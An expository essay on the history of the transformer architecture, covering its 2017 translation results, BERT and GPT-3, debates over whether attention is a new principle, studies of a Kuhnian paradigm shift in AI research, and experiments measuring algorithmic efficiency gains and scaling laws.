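The feed-forward network expands the 512 numbers to 2,048 and reduces them to 512 again. In an encoder layer, its two matrices contain about 2.1 million weights, compared with about 1 million in the attention matrices. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their output to their input, using the same kind of shortcut as the winning image network of 2015, and then rescale the sum to keep the numbers in a manageable range.

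The 2017 model has an encoder and a decoder, each with six such layers. Each decoder layer also draws on the encoder's output, much as in the 2014 translator. In the decoder's self-attention, the program sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. It can then train on every word of a known translation at once, without access to the word it is predicting at each position.

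### What the design costs

A self-attention layer connects any two tokens directly and takes a fixed number of sequential steps, however long the text is, whereas a recurrent layer needs *n* sequential steps for *n* tokens. However, self-attention compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons.

For a sequence of *n* tokens, each represented by a vector of length *d*, the number of operations per layer grows roughly as *n*²*d* for attention and *nd*² for a recurrent network. At *d* = 512, a 50-token sentence takes about 1.3 million operations with attention and 13 million with a recurrent layer. A 2,048-token document takes about 2.1 billion and 0.5 billion. Attention therefore needed less computation for the single sentences that translation systems handled in 2017, and its computation became a problem only when people wanted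 to use it on long documents.

The parallelism helps mainly in training. When generating text, a transformer still produces one token at a time, and it has to store the keys and values of all the earlier tokens, whereas a recurrent network's state stays the same size. Irie and Gershman note that developers therefore fix a maximum length, the context window, and that older tokens drop out of it.

### The translation results of 2017

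Vaswani and colleagues tested a base model with 65 million parameters (weights and other adjustable numbers) and a big one with 213 million. They estimated training compute from the training time, the number of graphics cards and the speed of each card. The table compares the two models with some of the earlier systems in the paper, including ensembles, which combine several separately trained networks.

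| System | German BLEU | French BLEU | Operations, German | Operations, French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's recurrent translator | 24.6 | 39.9 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 1.4 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S | 25.2 | 40.5 | 9.6 × 10¹⁸ | 1.5 × 10²⁰ |
| Recurrent network with expert layers | 26.0 | 40.6 | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²⁰ |
| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.4 | 41.3 | 7.7 × 10¹⁹ | 1.2 × 10²¹ |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ | 3.3 × 10¹⁸ |
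| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ | 2.3 × 10¹⁹ |

The base model's German result is the most impressive. It beat every earlier system, including the ensembles, after twelve hours of training on eight graphics cards, with about a third of the compute used by the least demanding rival. The big model scored another point higher but used as much compute as Google's earlier single network.

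In English-to-French translation, the base model scored lowest in this comparison. The big model scored highest, with about a fifth of the compute of the earlier system that used the least, but its margin is uncertain because its score is 41.8 in the paper's abstract and table and 41.0 in the text. The lower score would put it behind the ConvS2S ensemble.

The paper included one early sign that the transformer could do more than translate. With little tuning, a four-layer version learned to work out the grammatical structure of English sentences from about 40,000 examples. It scored 91.3, close to the 91.7 of the best specialised system trained on the same data. The team planned to try images, audio and video next.

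### From translation to GPT-3

OpenAI pretrained GPT (2018), a transformer, to predict the next token, then trained it further on labelled examples of each task, a step called fine-tuning. A few months later, Devlin, Chang and colleagues at Google (2018) described BERT, a transformer that uses the words on both sides of a gap. They chose 15% of the tokens at random, usually replaced them with a blank, and trained the network to recover them. The training text was 3.3 billion words from books and English Wikipedia. Fine-tuning for a new task took at most an hour on one of Google's specialised machines.

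Devlin and colleagues compared the systems on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. In RTE, the test with the least training data (2,500 examples), a system must judge whether one statement follows from another.

| System | GLUE average | RTE |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier results | 74.0 | 61.7 |
| LSTM with pretrained features and attention | 71.0 | 56.8 |
| GPT | 75.1 | 56.0 |
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 79.6 | 66.4 |
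| BERT, 340 million parameters | 82.1 | 70.1 |

Researchers could now use the same pretrained network for many tasks with only a small change to its last layer. Before, they had often designed a separate network for each task.

GPT-3 (2020) often made even fine-tuning unnecessary. A user could put a few examples of a task into the prompt, such as English words with their French translations, and the model would continue the pattern without any change to its weights. This ability, called few-shot or in-context learning, was first noticed in GPT-3, according to *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025), and large vision models have since shown it too.

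GPT-3's network differed surprisingly little from the 2017 transformer. In *The Transformer Revolution, Part 1*, Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) of the University of Cagliari reconstruct it from OpenAI's published description. It has a single stack of 96 layers with 96 attention heads each, and its vectors have 12,288 numbers. OpenAI moved the rescaling step to the start of each block, used a smoother function in the feed-forward networks, learned the position vectors and limited some of the attention to nearby tokens. With about 175 billion parameters, GPT-3 was roughly 2,700 times the size of the 2017 base model.

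The transformer also spread beyond text. Chace dates Google's first vision transformer to late 2020. A vision transformer cuts a picture into small squares and treats each as a token. It can then apply the same attention formula it would use for text, and attention replaces convolution as the main operation.

### Architecture, pretraining and scale

The 2017 paper accounts for only part of what GPT-3 could do, because the paper's own models had no pretraining. They learned translation from sentences that people had already translated, about 4.5 million pairs for German and 36 million for French.

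Pretraining predates the transformer. Researchers had for years pretrained the lists of numbers that represent single words, and had pretrained whole recurrent networks since 2015. ELMo, an LSTM-based system from early 2018, learned to predict text in both directions and set records on several language tasks. It supplied the features for the LSTM in the GLUE table.

The GLUE scores suggest that the training method mattered at least as much as the architecture. GPT scored 4.1 points more than the LSTM with ELMo's features, but it differed in its fine-tuning as well as its network. The smaller BERT scored 4.5 points more than GPT with the same number of parameters and almost the same design. The two differed mainly in their prediction task, direction of attention and training text. Tripling BERT's size added 2.5 points. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the architecture. Doing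 so requires training an LSTM and a transformer on the same text with equal compute, as later experiments did.

The transformer's clearest contribution was to make it easier to combine large amounts of text with large amounts of computing power. Unlabelled text was plentiful, and the transformer makes good use of many graphics cards because it can train on all positions of a text at once. Similarly, in 2012, convolution and fast code let an old training method work on a million photographs. It is therefore reasonable to date the second "big bang" to the transformer's invention in 2017, although GPT-3 has a better case if the measure is new abilities.

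### Is attention a new principle?

Giunti and Garavaglia (2026) argue in *The Transformer Paradigm* that the transformer introduced a new principle of inference, the stage at which a trained network processes new input. An ordinary layer's weights are fixed after training, but in attention the network computes some of the weights from the input.

In the worked example, the query (1, 0) gave the dot products 1, 0 and 1. An ordinary layer of three units would output the same numbers if its weights were (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), which are the keys of A, B and C. But the network computed these keys from the current text rather than learning them in training, so a different text would have given different keys. The values then act as the weights of a second layer, which turns 0.40, 0.20 and 0.40 into (6, 4). Giunti and Garavaglia conclude that a transformer first adapts its knowledge to the input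 and then applies it.

Giunti and Garavaglia also count these temporary weights, which they call dynamic parameters. For a prompt of *n* tokens in a network with *N* layers and *h* heads per layer, the number is

*D*(*n*) = *N*[*h*(*d*ₖ + *d*ᵥ) + 2*d*] × *n*

where *d*ₖ, *d*ᵥ and *d* are the lengths of a key, a value and a token's full vector. For GPT-3 this gives about 4.7 million per token. A full prompt of 2,048 tokens generates 9.7 billion, or 5.5% of the number of fixed parameters. The two researchers warn that this percentage does not measure how much the temporary weights matter.

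The count also shows a weakness in the argument. The term 2*d* comes from the shortcuts, because the definition also counts the numbers a block adds to its input as weights. In GPT-3, the shortcuts make up exactly half of the total. By the same definition, the 2015 image network also had dynamic parameters, as did the LSTM, whose gates multiply its stored numbers by factors computed from the input. *Artificial neural networks for neuroscientists* (2020) points out that gates and attention both work by multiplication. The main difference it identifies is that attention weights have a fixed total, so strengthening one weakens the others, while gates can all open or close together.

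Giunti and Garavaglia acknowledge two closer precedents, fast weights and hypernetworks. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) trace the history of fast weights in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*. The idea of weights that change with the input goes back at least to 1981. In 1991 Schmidhuber described a slow network that learns by gradient descent to set the weights of a fast one. At each step the slow network produces two vectors, now called a key and a value, multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other, and adds the resulting table to the fast weights.

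For A, B and C, these additions give the following fast weights *W* (with the values as columns and the keys as rows):

*W* = (10, 0)ᵀ(1, 0) + (0, 10)ᵀ(0, 1) + (5, 5)ᵀ(1, 1) = [15 5; 5 15]

Multiplying *W* by the query (1, 0) gives (15, 5). Attention without softmax or scaling gives the same result, 1 × (10, 0) + 0 × (0, 10) + 1 × (5, 5). Schlag and colleagues prove that the two calculations are equivalent in general. Schmidhuber again has a stake in the claim, but anyone can check the algebra.

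The equivalence does not extend to the standard transformer, because softmax prevents the program from merging all the keys and values into one table. A table for keys of length 64 can hold at most 64 associations without interference, whereas a standard transformer keeps every key and value separately. In the 2023 paper *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, recurrent networks with gates learned to reproduce the simplified attention, which has no softmax, and their solution also worked on inputs unlike those in training.

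Nine months before the transformer paper, *HyperNetworks* (Ha, Dai and Le, 2016) used a small recurrent network to adjust the weights of a larger LSTM at every step. Generating all the weights took too much memory, so the practical version only rescaled the rows of the weight matrices. It came close to the best results in predicting text character by character, and it improved a large translation system. Computed weights were therefore already useful in practice, but the LSTM still had to process its tokens in order.

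Giunti and Garavaglia reply that they claim only that computed weights are part of the transformer's ordinary operation, and that it combines them with parallel processing of a whole sequence and interaction between its tokens. They do not credit it with inventing such weights. They illustrate the effect of computed weights with a Turing test, in which a judge talks to a human and a machine and has to tell which is which. Judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human in 72.8% of tests when its prompt described a persona in 187 words, and in 35.5% when it had only a 21-word instruction. However, an LSTM's state also depends on every word of its prompt, so a large effect from a prompt is not evidence for computed weights in particular.

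A theorem from Google Research offers better support for the idea that a prompt acts like a change of weights. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, consider a layer that outputs *a* for a token alone and *a* + *δ* when other text precedes it. If *W* is the first weight matrix of the feed-forward network that follows, the added text has the same effect as changing *W* by

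Δ*W* = (*Wδ*)*a*ᵀ / ‖*a*‖²

since Δ*W* times *a* equals *Wδ*. The computer never makes this change, and the real weights are the same after the prompt as before. The proof also covers any layer that can take context into account, including a recurrent one, so it cannot show that attention is special.

The transformer seems to be more a new combination of existing ideas than a new principle. A 2014 translation model already computed a weighted average of vectors it had produced from the input, and ConvS2S already processed whole sentences in parallel. The transformer made attention the only way for tokens to exchange information, which removed the sequential steps that had slowed training.

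## Studies of the research community: did AI change paradigm?

AlexNet and the transformer both combined mostly existing parts, but a field can change paradigm without a new principle if its members abandon one way of working for another. Sociologists and philosophers have looked for such a change in publication records, interviews and careers. They have studied the years around 2012 much more closely than those around 2017.

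### The rivals of neural networks before 2012

In *Neurons Spike Back* (2018), the sociologists Cardon, Cointet and Mazières describe the history of AI as a long contest between two schools. The symbolic school held that thinking is the manipulation of symbols by rules, while the connectionist school held that intelligent behaviour emerges from many simple connected units. They found the same division in citations. When they linked authors who are often cited together in AI papers, the hundred most cited formed two clusters, a symbolic one that included McCarthy and Marvin Minsky and a connectionist one that included Hinton and LeCun.

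For a long time, the symbolic school received most of the funding. From 1964 to 1974, a small group at MIT, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford received 75% of what the US Air Force and the defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) spent on AI research. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that a network with a single layer cannot compute whether exactly one of two inputs is true, and funders cut their support for neural networks.

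However, symbolic AI was no longer deep learning's main opponent in 2012. Cardon and colleagues compared the citation impact of about 65,000 symbolic and 106,000 connectionist publications and found that the connectionist ones had taken the lead by the mid-1990s. That lead probably overstates their standing within machine learning, since a search for "artificial neural network" also finds papers by engineers who only used one as a tool. From 1995 to 2007, conferences kept rejecting neural network papers. One vision researcher recalled that when LeCun visited his laboratory, nobody wanted to have lunch with him.

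By then the support vector machine was the fashionable method, and its supporters objected to neural networks on theoretical grounds. A support vector machine's error is convex, meaning it forms a single valley, so a program that keeps going downhill is sure to reach the bottom, whereas a deep network's error has many dips and plateaus, and training may end in a poor one. LeCun replied that if a method works better than theory can guarantee, the theory is at fault. After the NIPS conference (now NeurIPS) refused the group's papers in 2007, the group took participants to a Vancouver hotel for its own meeting.

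### How contests became the measure of success

LeCun could appeal to results because the field had already agreed on how to measure them. Koch and Peterson trace this agreement to DARPA, drawing on 45 interviews with researchers, officials and executives. In the symbolic era, the agency gave large grants to a few leading figures and asked for little in return, while rival schools disagreed even about what a good theory of intelligence would look like. In 1985 a programme manager, Allen Sears, proposed a contest instead, in which teams would run their programs on data they had not seen and the most accurate program would win the grant.

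In the first contest, held in 1987 for speech recognition, a statistical model from the company BBN narrowly beat a rule-based system from Carnegie Mellon. It won decisively the next year against a larger field. Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering". The contests settled the question after years of argument, and the practice of comparing systems by a single score spread to research on language and vision.

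To get this clarity, researchers gave less weight to other virtues. Early papers in machine learning often plotted accuracy against the number of training examples, so methods that learned from little data got credit for it. Tables of final accuracy largely replaced these plots.

Contests alone did not make everyone use the same method. For 25 years, decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each popular at different times. Koch and Peterson point out that all were reasonably competitive with the data and computers of the time. Once large datasets and graphics cards gave neural networks a lasting advantage, the field had little reason to keep the alternatives, because it rewarded accuracy above everything else.

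Researchers disagree about the effect. *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past* (Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with 26 people who work on language technology. Some praised contests for bringing people together and for showing that some elegant methods performed badly. Others blamed contests for the neglect of neural networks until 2011, saying that funders would not support ideas that did not score well immediately. If these critics are right, the culture that made deep learning dominant had earlier held it back.

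### Who moved after 2012, and how they fared

Bao, Lu and Li (2026), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, followed 5,359 researchers who had published between 2003 and 2012 at NeurIPS or ICML, the two leading machine learning conferences of the time. They treated 2013 as the first year of the deep learning shift and used all 22,651 papers from the two conferences in the ten years before and the ten years after the shift began.

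Their main measure is persistence, or how similar a researcher's papers in a given year are to their earlier ones. To score it from 0 to 100, the team used a language model trained on scientific papers to convert titles and abstracts into lists of numbers, then compared the lists. The average score was 41. Applying deep learning to an old problem counts as a move away from earlier work. The team measured impact by ranking each paper's citations against those of all papers from the same conference and year. Their statistical model compares each researcher across different years and adjusts for earlier success and for the number and standing of co-authors.

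Before 2013, persistence had almost no relation to citation rank. Afterwards, ten more points of persistence were associated with a rank 1.77 percentile points lower, but also with 0.28 more papers a year. Most researchers had middling scores, between 25 and 50. Those who had published a lot the year before, or who worked in large and long-established teams, tended to move least. This may have been reasonable, since staying put kept up their output.

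The penalty is fairly small, and it is not certain that persistence caused it. Only about a fifth of it arose because some researchers' old topics had gone out of fashion. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the persistent ones published 0.84 more papers a year and ranked about one percentile point lower, but the difference in rank could easily be due to chance.

Persistence also doesn't measure where people moved to. Someone who had worked on neural networks since 2005 and kept doing so counts as persistent, and those whose early work was closest to deep learning published more after 2013. The penalty was near zero from 2013 to 2015 and largest in 2022, so it grew as the transformer spread, and the data can't separate a slow effect of 2012 from a second shift after 2017.

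Deep learning researchers founded their own conference, ICLR, in 2013. Over the next decade, the older conferences NeurIPS and ICML kept their prestige by publishing steadily more work on ICLR's characteristic topics, until the three resembled one another.

### Concentration on one approach

Koch and Peterson also counted how often five approaches appeared in 90,000 papers from 14 leading conferences between 1993 and 2018. Publications on deep learning rose sharply in 2013. The other approaches stayed roughly level, so their share of the fast-growing field shrank. This suggests that researchers new to the field did more to make deep learning dominant than those who switched from other approaches.

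These counts stop a year after the transformer appeared. The interviews by Gururaja and colleagues are more useful for the later period, but they can show only the range of opinion, because they involved just 26 people, recruited partly through one another's recommendations. The interviewees described a cycle that repeats every few years. After a key paper, many researchers apply its method to every available task. When the easy results run out, others study the method's flaws or look for something new. One interviewee, who had worked in computer vision, compared the rush after BERT with the one after AlexNet, when every other paper seemed to adapt an ImageNet network to a new dataset.

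Many interviewees called these changes of method "paradigm shifts", a far looser use of the term than Kuhn's, since the changes came every few years. When they spoke of larger cycles, they usually named pretrained models as the latest shift. They disagreed about whether making such models bigger was routine work or real exploration. Several felt the field had narrowed more than in earlier cycles, and one said anyone who tries to break the paradigm now gets bad reviews, which are "fatal these days".

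Funding also favored scaling existing methods over looking for new ones. According to Koch and Peterson, the US government spent over $6 billion on AI research in 2022, while Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent at least $20 billion. A scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computation guarantees some improvement, while an intellectual breakthrough is unpredictable. They conclude that network design saw essentially no major innovation between 2017 and 2021. That seems too strong because the vision transformer dates from 2020, although it was also an existing design applied to new data.

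### Whether the winning method was the best one

A method can take over a field without being the best one. Dotan and Milli (2020), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, argue that the rise of a type of model changes how researchers judge models. Deep learning needs more data and computing power than its rivals, which often do better on small datasets. When ImageNet appeared in 2009, sceptics asked why anyone would try to recognise thousands of objects before programs could recognise one. After 2012, many people took it for granted that progress required large datasets. The computing power used to produce leading results, which had doubled about every two years, began to double roughly every three and a half months.

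Dotan and Milli think this preference has political consequences. Expensive computing favours rich companies, makes everyone else dependent on them, and uses a lot of energy. Collecting large amounts of data can conflict with privacy. A researcher who cared more about these consequences than about a few points of accuracy could reasonably have judged the methods differently.

The argument is stronger against the idea of neutral progress than against the 2012 result itself. The losing teams chose to enter a contest with a million training pictures, and they lost by a measure they had accepted. Someone who shares every worry about energy and privacy can still agree that the network recognised photographs better than the other entries did.

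Some rival approaches may never have had a fair chance. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title as a term for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than the alternatives. Neural networks were at a disadvantage for decades because an ordinary processor handles instructions largely one after another and fetches its data through a narrow channel, whereas a network needs huge numbers of multiplications at once. Graphics cards, though made for games, happened to be good at this. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another group managed the same task with two processor cores and four graphics cards.

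Hooker thinks that deep learning may now benefit from the same kind of luck. A new chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop, so manufacturers design for methods that already sell. She suggests that this may hold back capsule networks, which are meant to keep track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips built for standard networks. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) extends the worry to transformers and suggests that researchers might neglect text diffusion, an alternative that refines a whole passage in steps. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) is more hopeful. It recommends that researchers create a market for future chips by writing algorithms for them early, but it also cites Kuhn's observation that a reigning paradigm influences which new tools people develop.

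Hooker's case is stronger for neural networks than for capsule networks. We have seen what neural networks can do on better machines, so we know that the hardware of the 1990s held them back. Nobody has seen capsule networks succeed on chips designed for them, and Hooker admits that it is hard to tell how an idea would have fared on different hardware. Running efficiently on existing machines is also a real advantage, even if it came about by luck.

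Publication counts and citations show that researchers adopted deep learning and concentrated their work on it, but not whether it was the best possible method. Finding that out would require putting comparable money, talent and chip design into the alternatives, which nobody has done.

### Kuhn's criteria applied to 2012 and 2017

Adoption and concentration are still what we would expect of a paradigm in Kuhn's sense. Dhar (2023) identifies four paradigms in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* and attributes each shift to a bottleneck in the previous paradigm.

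| Paradigm | Exemplar | Bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Expert systems | Rules that people write | Getting knowledge out of experts |
| Machine learning | Rules or networks learned from databases | Designing features by hand |
| Deep learning | Deep neural networks | Training for one task at a time |
| General intelligence | Pretrained deep networks | Common sense, still unsolved in 2023 |

Dhar places the transformer in the third paradigm and starts the fourth with pretraining. His scheme is useful as a history of engineering problems, but each of his paradigms adds a source of knowledge to the earlier ones, whereas in a Kuhnian revolution the community gives something up.

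Giunti and Garavaglia give the transformer more weight than Dhar does. They call it a new paradigm in a "limited but substantive Kuhnian sense", because it was successful enough to attract a growing community and open-ended enough to leave that community plenty to do. But they say it arose within deep learning and did not break with it completely. They therefore disagree with Dhar mainly over whether pretraining or the transformer's design deserves the credit for what followed.

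Neither deep learning's breakthrough in 2012 nor the transformer in 2017 followed a crisis. Symbolic AI had one in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems collapsed and funding dried up. Vision researchers in 2012 were still making slow progress and had not lost faith in their methods. One researcher told Cardon and colleagues that the leading figures were "all floored" when AlexNet's result was announced, which suggests they had not been waiting for a replacement. In 2017 recurrent translation models were also still improving, and the main complaint was that they took too long to train.

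Each event produced an exemplar. Researchers copied AlexNet almost at once, and they have copied the transformer for much longer than they copied AlexNet. Language researchers, though, seem to have most directly imitated BERT, a pretrained model, rather than the original 2017 transformer, which was a translation system.

The evidence on standards is more mixed. AlexNet won by the existing standard, accuracy on a shared test, but its success made it acceptable to ignore other standards, such as mathematical guarantees and an explanation of why a method works. Some researchers objected, including Ali Rahimi and Ben Recht, who received an award for older work at NeurIPS in 2017 and used their speech to compare deep learning to alchemy. LeCun answered that preferring methods because they come with a theory is like looking for lost keys under a street light when you dropped them somewhere else.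 The transformer caused no similar dispute, since its inventors used the same translation scores as earlier researchers.

Incommensurability, the lack of a common measure between rival paradigms, is hard to find in either case. Dotan and Milli note that Kuhn's best-known version concerns meaning, as when "mass" means one thing for Newton and another for Einstein. They see no such difference in machine learning, where people disagree only about how to compare models. The dispute over convexity was a disagreement of that kind, since one side wanted guarantees and the other wanted results. But most entrants to the image contest switched within a year or two, so the barrier can't have been high. After 2017, people who preferred recurrent networks and people who preferred transformers trained their models on the same data, by the same method, and compared the same scores.

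Deep learning thus partly fits Kuhn's scheme. It brought a new exemplar and changed what counted as good work, most clearly in computer vision, but no crisis preceded it. The transformer meets only one of the four criteria and is better described as an unusually productive exemplar within deep learning.

AI as a whole may better fit a different stage of Kuhn's scheme, the one in which a field acquires its first paradigm. Koch and Peterson describe the early field as a set of tribes that had not yet formed a paradigm. The contests that followed gave these tribes a common test, but they still had no common method. On that view, deep learning in 2012 became the first paradigm that most of the field shared, rather than overthrowing an earlier one. A further shift would then be AI's first revolution in the full Kuhnian sense, and its supporters would have to win over a much larger and more uniform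 community than supporters of deep learning did.

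## Experiments and trend data: how large the jumps were

Publication records show that researchers moved to deep learning and later to transformers, but not how much better the new methods were, because people sometimes abandon a method that is only slightly worse. Measuring the difference requires training old and new methods under the same conditions. The usual measure is the compute-equivalent gain. Suppose an old method needs 10²⁰ arithmetic operations to bring a language model's loss down to 3, and a new one needs 2 × 10¹⁹. The new method needs a fifth of the computing, so its gain is five.

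The gain from a design can vary with the scale of the training run. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers for mixture of experts, a design in which each token passes through only part of the network. The gain might be 1.1 in a run of 10²⁰ operations but 4 in a run of 10²⁵, so a researcher who tested the design only at the smaller scale would think it hardly worth using.

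The measure counts operations, not hours, so it misses the transformer's ability to train on all positions of a text at once, which is one of its main advantages. It also doesn't work if the old method cannot reach the target with any amount of computing. That may be the case for 2012, since nobody knows whether the hand-designed vision systems could have matched AlexNet with more computing. The experiments below therefore concern the transformer much more than AlexNet.

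### Removing components one at a time

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to find out which inventions had made language models more efficient. They started from a small modern transformer and swapped one component at a time for an alternative, usually an older one. They varied the function *f* inside the units, the method of encoding word order, the rescaling of numbers between layers, the step-size schedule, and the optimiser (the rule that turns gradients into weight changes). For each swap they measured how much compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

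Most of the changes individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Rescaling and the optimiser mattered most, and the step-size schedule made almost no difference. The gains also overlapped. At a loss of 5.3, all the changes together, including replacing the LSTM with a transformer, cut compute by a factor of 7.9, while multiplying the separately measured gains would give a factor of 21.7.

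These numbers were far too small to account for the progress other researchers had estimated. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used hundreds of published models to estimate that language models became about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues added estimates from the literature for mixture of experts, better data and better ways of cutting text into tokens, but still got a total gain of less than 100 times. They suspected that some of the missing progress appears only in larger models.

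### How the transformer's advantage grows

To test this, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text. The transformers had about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs 1.6 million to 20.5 million. The team tuned the step size separately for each design. It also trained an early-style transformer, with four components changed back to roughly their 2017 form. For each design the researchers took the best loss *L* at each amount of compute *C* and fitted a scaling law of the form

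*L* = 1.9 + *A* / *C*^α

The 1.9 is the loss that would remain even with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The exponent α determines how fast the rest of the loss falls. The last column of the table follows from the exponents.

| Design | Exponent α | Extra compute needed to halve the loss above 1.9 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.067 | about 31,000-fold |
| Early-style transformer | 0.089 | about 2,400-fold |
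| Modern transformer | 0.093 | about 1,700-fold |

The two transformers have almost the same exponent, so the improvements made to the design after 2017 reduce the compute needed by a roughly constant factor. The LSTM's exponent is clearly lower, so it falls further behind as the models grow. It needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer to reach a loss of 5.3, and 29 times as much to reach 4.4. At the compute levels typical of 2017, the team estimates a gap of about 77-fold. According to the fitted curves, the transformer's advantage slightly more than doubles with each tenfold increase in compute.

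This helps explain why the transformer could seem a modest improvement at first. Researchers usually try new ideas on small models, where its advantage is smallest. If we extend the fitted curves to smaller amounts of computation, the LSTM and the transformer perform equally well at around 10¹³ operations. A researcher with little computing power might reasonably have kept the LSTM.

But even a 77-fold gain is much larger than the savings in the original translation tests, where the transformer matched or beat competing models with roughly a third to a fifth of the compute. One reason is probably that the LSTM in this experiment was a plain single-layer model, whereas the best recurrent translation models of 2017 already used attention. Part of the gain may therefore come from the attention mechanism of 2014. There was a reason to use a single layer, though, since a two-layer version did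 worse at every size.

### The scaling laws and the share of progress they explain

The other change whose benefit grew with scale was a correction to how developers divided compute between model size and training data. Training a transformer takes about 6*ND* operations, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. With a fixed compute budget, a developer can therefore train a large model on little text or a smaller one on more.

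Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI proposed a rule for this in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They had found that loss falls smoothly and predictably as models, data and compute grow, and they recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind came to a different conclusion in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). Size and data should grow about equally, and their fitted formula was

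*L* = 406.4 / *N*^0.34 + 410.7 / *D*^0.28 + 1.69

The two rules give very different models for a budget of 1.3 × 10²² operations, which Gundlach and colleagues use as the typical level for 2023. Kaplan's rule gives about 50 billion parameters and 43 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.22 under Hoffmann's formula. The split that minimizes loss under that formula is about 6 billion parameters and 370 billion tokens, for a loss of 2.12. A developer who followed Hoffmann's rule could have reached 2.22 with 3.7 times less compute.

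Gundlach and colleagues then extended their curves to this budget and combined the results. Because efficiency gains multiply, they used logarithms to calculate each change's share.

| Change | Gain at 2023 compute | Share of total in log terms |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to early transformer, sized by Kaplan's rule | 352 | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Hoffmann's | 3.7 | 16% |
| Everything else they included | 2.6 | 12% |
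| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

The transformer and the new rule account for 88% of the reconstructed progress. The reconstructed total is still 6.5 times smaller than the 22,000 that Ho and colleagues estimated. Even if the whole difference came from small improvements that the team didn't measure, the two changes would account for about 72% of the larger total.

The budget for 2023 is about 100,000 times the compute of the largest runs in the experiment, so small errors in the extrapolated exponents matter a great deal. The models in those runs were also very weak. A loss of 4.4 means that a model gives the correct next token a probability of about 1% on average. When the team made the difference between the exponents 25% smaller or larger, while keeping the loss measured at 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. Without that constraint, it ranged from 17 to over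 two million. The two changes accounted for the larger share of the gain in all of these variants, so the finding that they dominated is more secure than any of the multipliers.

The LSTM's curve is also less certain than the transformer's, because researchers spent years learning how to train large transformers and hardly studied large LSTMs. The team admits that better settings might narrow the gap. Researchers have drawn wrong conclusions about scaling from small experiments before, and later work traced the error in Kaplan's rule partly to the small size of the models it was based on.

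### The case for gradual progress

Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) that the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. These gains came after AlexNet, which people remember as the jump. Ho and colleagues found a faster trend for language models, with efficiency rising about 2.8-fold a year, or doubling every eight months.

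*From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), attributes such gains largely to many incremental changes rather than a few breakthroughs like the transformer. It cites earlier work for this claim and does not measure the contributions itself. It also puts the rate of gain on AlexNet's task at threefold a year, which is hard to reconcile with a 44-fold gain over seven years.

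*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) provides direct evidence. For each year from 2019 to 2025, Patel and Han took a published recipe for building and training a model and a public text dataset, then trained models with different combinations of the two. At 10¹⁹ operations, newer data had improved efficiency 12-fold and newer recipes 3.7-fold. They judged the models by ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple-choice, because loss on one fixed text would not be a fair way to compare models trained on different data.

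Their result casts doubt on Gundlach and colleagues' assumption that better data had contributed at most a threefold gain. But it only covers the period from 2019, after the transformer had arrived, so it can't show whether 2017 was a jump. It suggests that published recipes brought no gain of similar size in the following six years, at least none visible at this scale.

Researchers long used Penn Treebank, a collection of newspaper text, to compare language models. Scores on it improved at a roughly steady pace from at least 2014 through 2018, with no clear break when the first transformers appeared. If the transformer had suddenly made models much better at predicting text, these scores should have jumped. However, the collection has only about a million words of training text, and in experiments the transformer has the least advantage when models are small and data is limited. The scores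 are therefore good evidence that the change was not sudden for most researchers at the time, but weak evidence about its eventual size.

A smooth curve can also come from a single invention. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that developers of notable models have increased their compute about fourfold a year. If the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with compute, measured efficiency will rise every year even if nobody invents anything else. The team illustrates this with a series of increasingly large transformers that use mixture of experts. Their efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but is always twice that of ordinary transformers of the same size.

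The trend data and the experiments are therefore easier to reconcile than they look. Ho and colleagues, whose smooth trend is the main evidence for gradual progress, attributed a 60-fold gain to the transformer, about two-fifths of their total in log terms. That total may also be too high. Larger models tend to be newer and to use better methods, which makes it hard to separate the effects of size and methods, and one later analysis suggests that correcting for this could lower the estimate about tenfold. The transformer's share would then be larger.

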